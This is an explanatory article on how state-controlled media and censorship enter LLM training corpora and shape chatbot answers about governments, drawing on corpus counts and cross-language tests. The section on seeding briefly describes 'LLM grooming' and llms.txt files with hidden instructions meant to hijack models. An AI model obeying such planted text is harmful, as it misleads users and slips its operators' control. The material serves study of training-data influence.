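# How state-controlled media and censorship shape what language models say about governments

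## How government control of the press reaches a language model

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a very large body of text that developers collect mostly from the web. Governments influence much of this text by owning news agencies, telling newspapers what to print and suppressing criticism, as they did long before chatbots existed. If enough of the resulting text ends up in a corpus, a model may describe a government more favorably than it otherwise would, even when the company that built the model has no connection with that government.

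*State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, May 2026), is the paper that tries to trace most of the path from state-controlled newspapers to chatbot answers. Its six studies examine China in detail and then compare 37 other countries.

### From web page to answer

Someone might ask a language model whether the president is doing a good job in a country whose government controls the newspapers. The relevant pages might include a state news agency's report of a speech, forty newspapers' reprints of that report, an exile's blog and a foreign paper's investigation. Several stages affect how much each page influences the model's answer.

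The first is the crawl. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages run by a nonprofit. It releases a new crawl almost every month, and the one for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages. According to Waight and colleagues, each month's crawl takes a roughly random sample of addresses from a much larger database, which the engineers built from a defunct search engine, site maps and known domains. A news agency with a hundred thousand articles in that database should therefore have far more pages sampled than an exile with fifty blog posts.

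Filtering comes next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building an English-language model at the Allen Institute for AI, including steps that commercial developers keep private. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. Automatic rules removed spam, adult sites, pages of the wrong length, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. A multilingual model needs different filters, since about 60% of the documents in Common Crawl are not in English. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) sorted those documents by language and adjusted the rules for each language. The rules in both projects concern the form and quality of a page, so they keep a well-edited report from a state agency but might remove a dissident's rough forum post.

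Then developers remove duplicates. In Olmo 3, exact copies made up 67% of what the filters had let through, and removing near-copies and repeated passages as well left 9.7 billion documents. Forty identical reprints of the president's speech become one, which partly offsets the advantage of a government that makes every newspaper print the same thing. But a page that carries half of the official report among local stories and advertisements is not a near-copy of any other page, so comparing whole documents does not remove it. In a corpus whose makers had already removed duplicates, Waight and colleagues found pages that shared wording with Chinese government-coordinated articles, and most of these pages overlapped with the articles only in part.

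Some developers also repeat pages after removing duplicates. Ettinger and colleagues repeated the pages with the highest automatic quality scores up to seven times. Penedo and colleagues repeated pages up to ten times, depending on how many copies had existed before duplicates were removed. In most of the languages they checked, their filters rejected a smaller share of pages with a moderate number of copies than of pages with none or very many, so they repeated the moderately copied pages most. Whether a scripted news story falls in that moderate range has to be measured, and the answer will differ between languages.

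Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The training program goes through the corpus, which for Olmo 3 is 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and at each point compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the real token more likely. If sentences that begin with the president's name mostly go on to mention wise leadership, that continuation becomes more likely too. Training shifts a great many probabilities slightly, rather than storing a verdict on the president that an engineer could look up and correct.

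A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training teaches it to answer them, using example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for good results. Post-training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 9 days, compared with 47 for all earlier stages. This stage may reduce a pro-government slant learned from the corpus, because a developer can train the model to give both sides or to decline political judgements. A developer can also train in a political position directly, either by choice or because a government that regulates it demands one. Much of the alarm over the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 concerned this kind of control. Praise for China's government from a Chinese company's model is therefore weak evidence about the corpus, because regulation could explain it just as well.

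The last stage is retrieval, which happens only when a user asks a question. Many chatbots then search the web and draw their answer from the pages they find. An answer about a president may therefore rest on a state news agency's bulletin from that morning, which the model was not trained on. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an advocacy think tank in Washington, ended each of its test questions to chatbots with "Cite your sources". FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) reports that what it calls state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57% of the responses, and attributes this partly to the kind of outlet that AI training relies on. That explanation confuses training with retrieval, because a cited link usually shows what a search returned that day and is poor evidence of what the model learned months earlier.

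### Three ways a state changes the text

The simplest way for a government to influence a language model is to publish a lot of material for free. Governments do this to persuade their own citizens and foreigners, and the crawlers that collect training data pick it up along with everything else. A small side study of official vaccine schedules by Waight and colleagues suggests that public health agencies can influence models the same way, for benign purposes.

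Censorship keeps criticism of the government out of the corpus, so the same amount of praise has less to offset it. If editors know that an article about the president's bank accounts will get the paper closed, it doesn't get written, and if one does appear, the censor takes it down before a crawler can collect it. Censorship is harder to study than flooding because the missing articles can't be counted. The two also reinforce each other, because a thousand favourable articles have more influence when the twenty hostile ones are missing.

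The third way is seeding, also called "LLM grooming", which means publishing text so that models will learn or retrieve it. The best-known suspected case is the "Pravda" network of pro-Russian websites, though its purpose is disputed. Companies also write for language models, to sell things. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 llms.txt files, which site owners publish for language models to read, from its July 2026 crawl. A few contained hidden instructions meant to hijack the model.

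Seeding is the only route that requires someone to intend to influence a model. A censor in 2014 who was thinking about newspaper readers could still have changed what a chatbot tells people in 2026. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article by the *Nature* study's researchers, reports no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past, but predicts that they will try from now on. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, adds in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that the findings are not evidence of AI companies currying favour either. Finding state text in a corpus therefore doesn't show that anyone meant to influence a model, though the text may still affect the model's output.

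### Why state outlets are easy to collect

Independent newspapers need readers to pay, and many now want AI companies to pay too. State outlets get their money elsewhere and want the widest possible audience, which Waight and colleagues suggest may be why they often have no paywall.

Publishers can also turn crawlers away with robots.txt, a file that lists which automated visitors may read a site, though compliance is voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation ones. The share for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. The study did not examine state media as a group, so it supports only by analogy the argument that outlets with a message to spread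 are less likely to block crawlers than outlets that depend on subscriptions. Many news sites also block AI systems from retrieving their pages for live search, which is separate from training on them. FDD cites a count by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71% of major news sites did so.

The asymmetry is smaller in the archive than these figures suggest, because the blocks are recent and the corpora include pages collected years earlier. The crawls behind FineWeb2, for example, run from 2013 to April 2024. An investigation by *The Atlantic* in November 2025 also found millions of paywalled articles in the archive, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) denies that its crawler goes behind paywalls and says the crawler obeys robots.txt. It also explains that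 Common Crawl cannot edit archive files once they are published, so a publisher's objection mainly affects later crawls. A model trained on the older archive has probably seen plenty of independent journalism, at least in English.

Publishing more pages gives official text more chances of being selected for a training corpus. Once the text is in the corpus, a model learns a phrase more readily if it appears many times. Official language is unusually uniform. A party slogan or a leader's full title appears in the same form in a newspaper, on a county government's website and in a school's announcement, whereas critics word the same complaint in many different ways.

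This does not apply to every outlet that a state pays for. "State media" in the broad sense covers any outlet that a state owns, runs or funds, including public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC. Government control of the editorial line is what matters for how a model describes the president. The BBC can run a damaging story about a prime minister, and adding more of its text to a corpus would not obviously help the government of the day. The BBC also does not make its text freely available for training. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, reports that it blocks the crawlers of the AI search service Perplexity, which still cites it widely.

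Commercial newspapers in China print articles that the government has scripted, so a list of state-owned outlets would miss those articles. The *Nature* paper traces state-coordinated media, which is text that a government wrote or selected, wherever it appears. Any headline figure for "state media" needs checking against these distinctions. FDD, for instance, counts Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, in the same total as Pravda and China Daily.

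### The chain of claims

An investigator must establish five things, each with a different kind of test, before concluding that control of the press has changed what a chatbot tells users about the president.

State media text can influence a model directly only if it is in the training corpus. Researchers can search a public corpus for the addresses of government sites or, better, for passages that match known official articles. The large commercial developers do not publish their corpora, so researchers can only infer from public ones how much of this text the closed ones contain. These searches also cannot detect what censors removed, so researchers have to compare the corpus with a source the censors did not reach.

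Next, the model has to have learned the official text. A developer may have filtered the text out, or the model may have retained nothing of it. Researchers usually test for memorization by giving the model the opening of a distinctive official passage and checking whether it produces the rest. This test works on closed models, and a success is good evidence that the passage, or something very close to it, was in the training text. A failure is only weak evidence that the passage was absent, because a model may be unable to reproduce most of the text it was trained on. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that one model with six billion weights could reproduce about 1% of its training data.

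A model that can recite the president's speech word for word might still give a harsh assessment when asked for one, so memorization doesn't show that the text changes the model's answers. To test that, researchers would ideally train two large models from scratch on corpora identical except for the state's contribution, but this costs far too much. Instead, they use continued pretraining, in which they take a model with public weights, train copies of it on different sets of added documents, and ask each copy the same questions. The comparison is more informative if one copy gets official news and another gets ordinary web pages in the same language, because a difference between their answers then cannot come merely from extra training in that language. Of the five tests, only this one isolates a cause, but its conditions are artificial because text added late in training probably affects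 a model more than text added early.

Researchers also need to test whether the effect appears in products that people use, which they can do only by asking questions and comparing answers. Since most of a government's text is in its own language, they ask the same question about the president in that language and in English, and have people or another model judge which answer is more favourable. Using questions from real users helps check that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory. A gap between the languages is consistent with the theory, but it could have other causes. Writers in a language may think better of their own country even without censorship, or post-training may have worked less well outside English. If a chatbot searches the web, the pages it retrieves could also cause the gap.

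The last claim is that the pattern appears in other languages. If press control is the cause, the gap should be wider for countries with less press freedom and should shrink or vanish for those with more. The test compares many countries, and it works best where one country is home to most speakers of its language, because that government's media then dominate the text. The comparison can show only a correlation, and countries with less press freedom differ from the rest in many other ways. A separate question is whether one government's text also shifts answers in languages it hardly publishes in, which continued pretraining can test directly.

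## Counting state-media text in a training corpus

Researchers who search a public corpus for official text can get very different results depending on whether they match web addresses or wording. About 0.2% of the Chinese-language pages in one large corpus have state-media addresses. In another corpus, the wording of 1.64% of the Chinese-language pages matches text that the government wrote or selected.

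### Matching web addresses

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) used web addresses to build WorldStateMedia, an open dataset of state-media articles taken from training corpora. It started from State Media Monitor, a database that sorts outlets into seven levels of government control, and merged those levels into two groups, controlled and independent. The controlled group includes "captured" outlets, which a government controls without necessarily owning them. State Media Monitor (2025) classified 512 of 606 outlets as captured or controlled.

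The researchers asked the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo for the web address of each station, newspaper and agency that the outlets run. They checked the answers by hand and searched for the correct address when the model was wrong. This gave them 1,183 addresses for 640 outlets. They then used a program to collect every page from those addresses in FineWeb, a corpus of English pages from crawls between 2013 and 2025, and in its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb2.

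Matching documents to a list of outlets takes little work, and it can be done even in languages the researchers can't read. But it counts everything a listed outlet publishes, including a state agency's football results as well as its report of the president's speech. It also misses copies of the speech published elsewhere, such as in unlisted newspapers or on a blog.

Counting by web address also produces less obvious errors. Li and colleagues' list holds current addresses, so a search of earlier crawls may miss an outlet that has since moved. Countries whose state media work mainly through radio and television, such as India, hardly appear. Waight and colleagues, who ran address searches to check their own results, note that one site's address sometimes contains another's, which produces a false match. They also note that when developers remove duplicates, the copy they keep may be on an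 unlisted site, so the outlet that first published the text seems to have contributed nothing.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for 34 European languages. Its developers removed blacklisted sites in every language, including outlets under EU sanctions, and also filtered Russian-language pages by topic. They added the topic filter because most Russian-language web text comes from inside Russia, where the law allows up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine. That law also affects what people write on ordinary sites, so excluding a list of outlets can't remove all of its influence.

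### Matching wording

Comparing wording can find state-media text on unlisted sites, but it requires a collection of official articles. Waight and colleagues split every document into overlapping sequences of five words. For example, "The president met a delegation from Hanoi" contains three: "the president met a delegation", "president met a delegation from" and "met a delegation from Hanoi". Writers working independently rarely produce many of the same sequences, apart from stock phrases, so a large overlap suggests copying.

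They scored each pair of documents with cosine similarity, a common measure of overlap. In a simplified form that counts each distinct sequence once, the score is

shared / √(a × b)

where a and b are the numbers of distinct sequences in the two documents, and "shared" is the number that occur in both. Identical documents score 1, and documents with nothing in common score 0. Suppose a web page has 900 distinct sequences, an official article has 400, and 150 occur in both. The square root of 900 × 400 is 600, and 150/600 is 0.25. Waight and colleagues counted 0.2 or more as a match, so this page matches.

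The threshold is low because a web page usually contains menus, advertisements and other articles along with the copied text. If a page includes the whole of a 400-sequence official article, its score is √(400/b), where b is the number of sequences on the page. The page still matches when it has 10,000 sequences, 25 times as many as the article.

Short quotations fall below the threshold. The 900-sequence page must share 120 sequences to match, which takes an unbroken passage of 124 words, or more words if the shared text is in several pieces. The median sentence in a sample of the official articles has 22 words, so a blog post that quotes two sentences of the president's speech to mock them doesn't count, which is probably what an investigator wants. Paraphrases and translations don't count either, even when they repeat the government's argument faithfully.

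To test the threshold, two research assistants read a random sample of pairs and judged whether the overlap came from copying, either directly or from a common source. Of the pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged 85.6% copied and the other 94.8%, and both found more copying at higher scores. They agreed on 88.2% of all pairs, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Some matches are therefore false, but even applying the stricter assistant's rate for the 0.2 to 0.3 band to every match would remove only about one in seven.

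The assistants also judged whether the two documents in a pair had the same main subject. They most often answered that there was no main subject to compare, usually because the web page was a jumble of unrelated items. So a match means that a substantial amount of official wording appears somewhere on the page.

### Official wording on the Chinese web

Waight and colleagues applied this test to the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens derived from Common Crawl. They compared these documents with two collections of state-coordinated media. The larger collection holds 530,694 articles that party and commercial newspapers in China printed between 2012 and 2022 on the central government's orders. Some of the same researchers had earlier identified these among about 10 million newspaper articles by tracing them to government scripts. The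 smaller collection holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Communist Party's Publicity Department.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. The share was higher among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

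Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a government address or from one of the 3,383 Chinese news sites that the researchers listed. The two sites with the most matches are one owned by the party's Beijing committee, with 4,059, and Xinhua, the largest state news agency, with 3,333. But the top ten also include a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Together the ten supply about 21,000 matches, under 1% of the total.

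Waight and colleagues think some of this text comes from crawled newspapers that have to print the government's scripts. They think more of it probably comes from standard official phrasing that has spread across the Chinese internet without anyone ordering each site to use it. The 1.64% therefore measures how far official wording has spread, not the share of pages that the government placed.

Government and news sites supply 7.64% of all the Chinese documents and 12.2% of the matched ones. By these shares, roughly 2.6% of pages on those sites match, compared with 1.6% of pages elsewhere. An investigator who relied on the site list would miss about seven-eighths of the matches and collect many pages without scripted text. The list is probably incomplete, so the true share of matches from such sites may be somewhat higher than 12.2%, but it would have to be several times higher for the method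 to work.

The 1.64% figure probably understates the state's total contribution, because the two collections contain only part of what the Chinese government scripts or selects. Waight and colleagues also compared a 5% sample of CulturaX with 7.2 million Xinhua articles and nearly 90,000 transcripts of the main evening television news. Match rates were higher, and again especially high for political subjects. The rates for football and the weather also rose because Xinhua covers both, so the larger figure includes ordinary news as well as propaganda. The newest source in CulturaX is a release from January 2023, and the corpora used to train current commercial models may be different.

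The researchers also compared official wording with Wikipedia text. Only 0.0402% of the Chinese documents come from a Wikipedia address, so documents with official wording are about 41 times as numerous. That ratio overstates the difference, because official text was counted by wording and Wikipedia text by address, which misses copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. The researchers therefore also matched documents against the wording of 745,640 Chinese Wikipedia articles, using the same threshold. They found matches in 0.13% of the documents, which lowers the ratio to about 12 and makes for a fairer comparison.

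Documents from mainland government and court websites make up 1.65% of the corpus. This is almost exactly the share of documents that match official wording, but the similarity is a coincidence, as the two groups contain mostly different documents.

### Counts for 114 languages

Matching text by its wording depended on years of work to identify one government's scripts. Li and colleagues' address list covers many more governments. WorldStateMedia has 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

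Many of the 118 million pages are repeats. FineWeb excludes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because models trained on more thoroughly deduplicated text did worse. A page that appears in ten crawls is counted ten times. Counting each address once reduces the total to 58 million, and almost all of the reduction is in English, which falls from 79 million to 21 million. The lower total is a better estimate of the number of different articles, but a model trained on the corpus would be trained on the repeats too, so the higher total better reflects its training data.

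State media's share of the text varies greatly between languages. The totals include editorially independent broadcasters as well as outlets that a government controls, so they overstate how much of the text comes from controlled outlets. In Uyghur, state media supply 17.8% of all pages, and controlled outlets supply 58.5% of those. Multiplying the two shows that controlled outlets supply about 10% of all Uyghur pages. The last column of the table does the same calculation for other languages in Li and colleagues' counts.

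| Language | Pages in FineWeb2 | State media, % of all pages | Controlled outlets, % of state-media pages | Controlled outlets, % of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8 | 58.5 | 10.4 |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 586,000 | 7.0 | 95.5 | 6.7 |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8 | 85.1 | 5.8 |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3 | 62.8 | 5.2 |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3 | 83.3 | 4.4 |
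| Turkish | 95 million | 3.4 | 91.4 | 3.1 |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0 | 94.0 | 0.9 |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2 | 74.8 | 0.15 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Belarusian and Norwegian Nynorsk have almost the same share of state media, but the two cases are very different for an investigator. A high share can also be a small amount of text. State media makes up 10% of the Uyghur pages, or about 17,000 pages, but 0.9% of the Russian pages, or about 6.6 million. Li and colleagues left out languages with fewer than 100,000 pages, where one prolific state website could make up an even larger share.

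The controlled share of Uyghur text could be anywhere from 10% to 18%, because the state-media pages not labelled as controlled have no label at all. More than a third of the state-media pages in Turkmen and Belarusian are also unlabelled. The share for each language combines the outlets of every government that publishes in it. In Uyghur, these may include Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds and which Li and colleagues place in the controlled group. It would therefore be a mistake to quote 10% as the Chinese government's share of Uyghur text.

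### Why the two counts of Chinese differ

Li and colleagues' figure for Chinese is 0.2%, while Waight and colleagues' is 1.64%. The two teams used different corpora, but the gap comes mainly from what they counted. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites. Waight and colleagues counted official wording on any site, and found about seven-eighths of it outside the government and news sites they knew of. If they had counted only the matches on those sites, their figure would also have been 0.2%. That agreement is partly coincidental, because Li and colleagues include pages such as an outlet's football results and leave out government departments' websites.

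Most of the 0.2% comes from outside mainland China. FineWeb2 contains 419,000 pages from China's state media across all languages, which is at most 0.07% of its 636 million Chinese-language pages. The rest of the Chinese-language state media presumably comes from places such as Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and from foreign broadcasters with Chinese services. About a quarter of it comes from independent outlets.

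The list may also miss some Chinese state-media pages. Li and colleagues list only the English section of Xinhua's website as the agency's address. If their program searched for that address exactly as written, it would have missed Xinhua's Chinese-language articles. Anyone using WorldStateMedia to study a single country should first check that country's entries in the list, which takes minutes.

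### The rise from 39% to 93%

In WorldStateMedia, controlled outlets supplied 39% of English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in mid-2025. Their share rose mainly because independent state media shrank. State media fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages over that period. Multiplying the shares shows that independent state media fell from about 0.22% of all English pages to about 0.01%, while controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% to about 0.18%.

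Controlled outlets had roughly 300,000 pages in the first crawl and 350,000 in the last, while independent public broadcasters fell from about 470,000 to about 20,000. Most of the change therefore comes from the independent broadcasters, which have almost disappeared from the newest crawls.

The result also depends on starting the comparison in 2013. In early 2017, state media reached about 0.6% of English pages, and 64% of that came from controlled outlets, or close to 0.4% of all English pages. A comparison starting then would show that the controlled outlets' share has since fallen by more than half.

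Two abrupt changes produced this path. In late 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. Around 2024 the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute the later change to publishers opting out of web crawlers. They infer this from the page counts and acknowledge that changes in the make-up of the crawls can affect such trends. Still, the timing fits Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' finding that reputable news sites have increasingly blocked crawlers since September 2023, and it is hard to think of another reason why independent outlets in particular would disappear.

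The effect on a model depends on how its developer uses the archive. A developer who trained only on the mid-2025 crawl would have about 16 pages from controlled outlets for every page from an independent state outlet. Pooling many crawls reduces the imbalance, because pages collected before an outlet opted out stay in the archive. From late 2016 to mid-2023, the controlled share of state-media pages stayed between 52% and 71%. The effect of blocking should therefore build up slowly and be strongest for recent events, which the older crawls can't contain. Private newspapers are also blocking crawlers, and WorldStateMedia doesn't include them, so the loss of independent journalism is larger than these figures show.

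The controlled share also depends on which year's outlet labels are used. State Media Monitor reassesses outlets every year, but Li and colleagues applied its 2025 labels to pages from all years. When they used the 2022 labels instead, the trend still held, but the controlled share rose from 33% to 82%.

State Media Monitor classed the US Agency for Global Media (USAGM), the federal agency that runs Voice of America, as independent from 2022 to 2024 and as state-controlled from 2025. The change affects about 9 million English pages, or 12% of the English articles in the dataset. State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* cites the March 2025 executive order to dismantle the agency and the appointment of politically aligned managers. Nearly all the crawls in the dataset predate that order, so a Voice of America report from 2015 counts as state-controlled because of government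 actions in 2025.

The label also covers more outlets in WorldStateMedia than in its source. State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025, updated October 2026) applies it only to Voice of America and the Office of Cuba Broadcasting, which are part of the federal government. Li and colleagues also apply it to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia, which are separate non-profit organisations that the agency funds and that State Media Monitor wants assessed individually.

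The obvious remedy is to label each page by the outlet's status in the year of the crawl, which Li and colleagues plan to do. *State Run Media*, an earlier list of outlets from the same project, already includes separate labels for 2022, 2023 and 2024. For crawls before 2022, someone would have to judge from other evidence how independent an outlet was at the time.

### What to divide by

Controlled outlets account for 0.18% of English pages but probably a larger share of political text, because most web pages have nothing to do with governments. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the mostly English corpora behind three open models and used language models to classify the documents. On average, about 5% of the pretraining documents leaned politically left or right, and the rest were largely non-political. If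 every page from a controlled outlet were political, such pages would make up about 3% of political text in English. The real figure must be lower, since state outlets also publish plenty of sport and weather, and the classifier might well label a dry report of a summit as neutral.

Li and colleagues suggest dividing by the number of news pages but did not do so themselves. *INFINI-NEWS Corpus* could be a starting point. It holds 1.36 billion articles from Common Crawl's news crawl, collected between August 2016 and April 2026, and anyone can search it by phrase. An investigator could calculate what share of the articles in a given language come from controlled outlets. That share would apply only to the news crawl, not to FineWeb or any other corpus that a developer has used to train a model.

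All of these figures count pages, but a model learns from tokens. If state agencies publish many short bulletins, their share of the tokens will be smaller than their share of the pages, and if they print leaders' speeches in full, it may be larger. Developers also change the proportions when they repeat some pages and not others. A count of pages in a public corpus is therefore a rough guide to the text used to train a model, even one trained on that corpus.

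The most relevant comparison for explaining why a chatbot praises a president is with other pages about the president in the same language. Waight and colleagues' keyword shares come closest to this, so their 3% to 24% deserves more attention than their 1.64%. But the shares depend on the keywords. To count as a page about a plenum of the party's Central Committee, for example, a document had to contain the Chinese terms for Communist Party, Central Committee and plenary session together. People who use all three terms are often copying from an official text, so the match rate is bound to be high. A search for Xi Jinping's full name also misses pages that refer to him only by a nickname. Anyone repeating the count for another country should include the informal names that critics use and report how much the share changes as a result.

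## Finding what censorship has removed

Counting the pages in a corpus doesn't show how much text censors have kept out of it. If a corpus contains three pages about a jailed lawyer, censors may have deleted hundreds of others, editors may have avoided the case, or few people may have known about it. An investigator therefore has to estimate how much text there would have been without censorship, usually from an uncensored source on the same subjects.

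Dead links don't show how much text censorship has removed, because old pages also disappear when a company closes or an owner stops paying for hosting. It isn't clear how much of the older Chinese web has vanished for each reason. Some text also never reached the open web. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) attributes the shortage of good Chinese training text partly to the fragmentation of China's internet, where people do much of their writing inside apps that web crawlers can't easily read. And a page that Common Crawl collected in 2016 and a censor deleted in 2018 may still be in a model's training text.

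A more direct test is to search the corpus for articles that someone saved before censors deleted them. China Digital Times, a website that tracks Chinese censorship, keeps an archive of such articles. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek-R1, cites this archive. Most web pages never get into any given corpus, so a low hit rate would mean little unless the investigator compared it with the rate for surviving articles from the same sites and years.

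### Two encyclopedias

Before ChatGPT was released, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia, which China has blocked completely since May 2015, with the censored Baidu Baike, its main substitute on the mainland. Baidu Baike's editors must register their real names, and reviewers check each edit before it appears. Some gaps were obvious. Baidu Baike had no page on the June 4th Incident, the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen protests, and when the researchers tried to create one on the student leader Wu'erkaixi, the site returned an error.

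To find out whether the remaining text was different too, they used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for word meanings. An algorithm called Word2Vec had produced 300 numbers for each word from each encyclopedia, giving similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. The cosine of the angle between two lists is higher when the words are more closely related in that encyclopedia's text. The favourability of a word is then

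average cosine with positive words − average cosine with negative words

Yang and Roberts averaged this over the words in each of ten categories, such as democracy and surveillance. They divided the difference between the two encyclopedias by the standard deviation to get an effect size. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

They used two sets of positive and negative words. One set reflects party propaganda, which associates China's system with stability and prosperity and Western democracy with chaos and decline. The other comes from a general dictionary of evaluative words. A negative number in the table means Baidu Baike was less favourable than Wikipedia, and an asterisk marks a p-value of 0.05 or less.

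| Category | Propaganda words | General dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62* | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50* | −0.56* |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33* |
| Collective action | −0.66* | −0.09 |
| Figures the party denounces | −0.91* | 0.50 |
| Social control | 0.70* | 0.68* |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73* |
| Communist Party | 1.05* | 1.39* |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27* |
| Figures the party praises | 0.59* | 1.17* |

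Most of the results fit what the researchers expected, but several depend on the choice of words. For example, "freedom" is closer to "chaos" and "decline" in Baidu Baike, but it is no less favourable when measured with the general dictionary.

The results for dissidents and other figures the party denounces were contradictory. Yang and Roberts suggest that Baidu Baike has too little text about these people for the algorithm to place their names reliably. Of 18 such figures, 12 had more links from Wikipedia pages than from Baidu Baike pages, although Wikipedia was a sixteenth of the size. Sparse text would explain an erratic result, but the difference measured with the general dictionary is large enough that it would probably have been significant in a test for the opposite direction. Another possible reason is that Wikipedia describes dissidents' arrests and prison sentences, which puts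 negative words near their names. When censors remove a subject almost entirely, counting mentions is more informative than scoring their tone.

The researchers then tested whether these differences affect a practical tool. They trained classifiers to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same hand-labelled examples and changing only which encyclopedia the embeddings came from. Overall accuracy was nearly the same. The best type of classifier was right 82.8% of the time with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed a problem.

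However, the errors differed by subject. With Baidu Baike's embeddings, the simplest classifier scored headlines about freedom 0.13 lower on average, and the most accurate one scored them 0.04 lower. All three types of classifier scored headlines about figures the party praises 0.06 higher. Scores for headlines about the party itself differed little, even though the embeddings differed most there. A strong association in the training text therefore doesn't always have much effect on the output.

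Wikipedia isn't a neutral standard either. A classifier built on it wrongly gave a positive label to a headline asking whether freedom was to blame for cancel culture. The version built on Baidu Baike wrongly gave a negative label to a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong would have democracy like Taiwan's.

Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they can't isolate censorship from other differences between the encyclopedias. Their comparison also can't separate the removal of criticism from the addition of official wording, because Baidu Baike lets editors of sensitive pages cite only government outlets. Embeddings from the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, differed from Wikipedia's about as much as Baidu Baike's did. Censorship has affected Wikipedia too, since the blocks drove away mainland editors. Even without censorship, Baidu Baike would probably have had more mainland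 contributors than Wikipedia and might have criticized the party less.

Large models learn from far more than encyclopedias, and Baidu has an advantage in this broader training data too. In CulturaX, Waight and colleagues counted about two and a half times as many documents from Baidu's sites as from Chinese Wikipedia.

### The same question in two scripts

In a modern language model, the numbers that represent a word change with its context, and commercial developers don't release them. Researchers therefore study the models' answers. In *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs*, Ahmed and Knockel (2024) suggested that training on censored text could unintentionally change the views in a model's answers. For *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) then tested seven models from American companies between November 2024 and January 2025.

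The researchers asked each model to "tell me about" a subject, once in the Simplified characters of mainland China and once in the Traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong. The prompts were otherwise the same, so grammar and translation can't explain a difference. The subjects were 1,147 sensitive ones, including political prisoners and keywords that trigger censorship on Chinese platforms, and 491 ordinary nouns as a control. They asked each question ten times.

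A classifier trained to tell Baidu Baike articles from Chinese Wikipedia articles scored the answers. It sorted 99.98% of unseen encyclopedia articles correctly. It was 91% accurate at telling news articles in Chinese state media from those in the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Those outlets differ in style and choice of stories as well as in censorship, so the label "censored" means that an answer resembles mainland text, whether or not censorship is the reason.

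When the researchers asked in Chinese, four of the seven models gave significantly more "censored" answers in Simplified characters than in Traditional ones. One of the four, Llama 3.2, also showed a significant difference for ordinary nouns. The other three, GPT-4o and two Gemini models, did not. The two Claude models showed the reverse pattern, with almost no "censored" answers in Simplified characters and a substantial share in Traditional ones.

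The researchers also tested whether answers in Simplified characters expressed weaker opinions. Four models showed this for sensitive subjects, but two of them showed a difference for ordinary nouns too. The other two, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, had not given more "censored" answers in Simplified characters, so no model had a clear result on both tests. The control set is also less than half the size of the sensitive set, so a difference of the same size is harder to detect there. It would have been better to compare how large the differences were in the two sets.

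Ahmed and colleagues treated a significant difference in refusals between Simplified and Traditional Chinese as possible evidence of censorship, whichever script had more refusals. Five of the seven models refused more often in Traditional characters, the opposite of what we would expect from mainland censorship. The companies' safety training probably accounts for much of this, since sexual subjects drew the most refusals.

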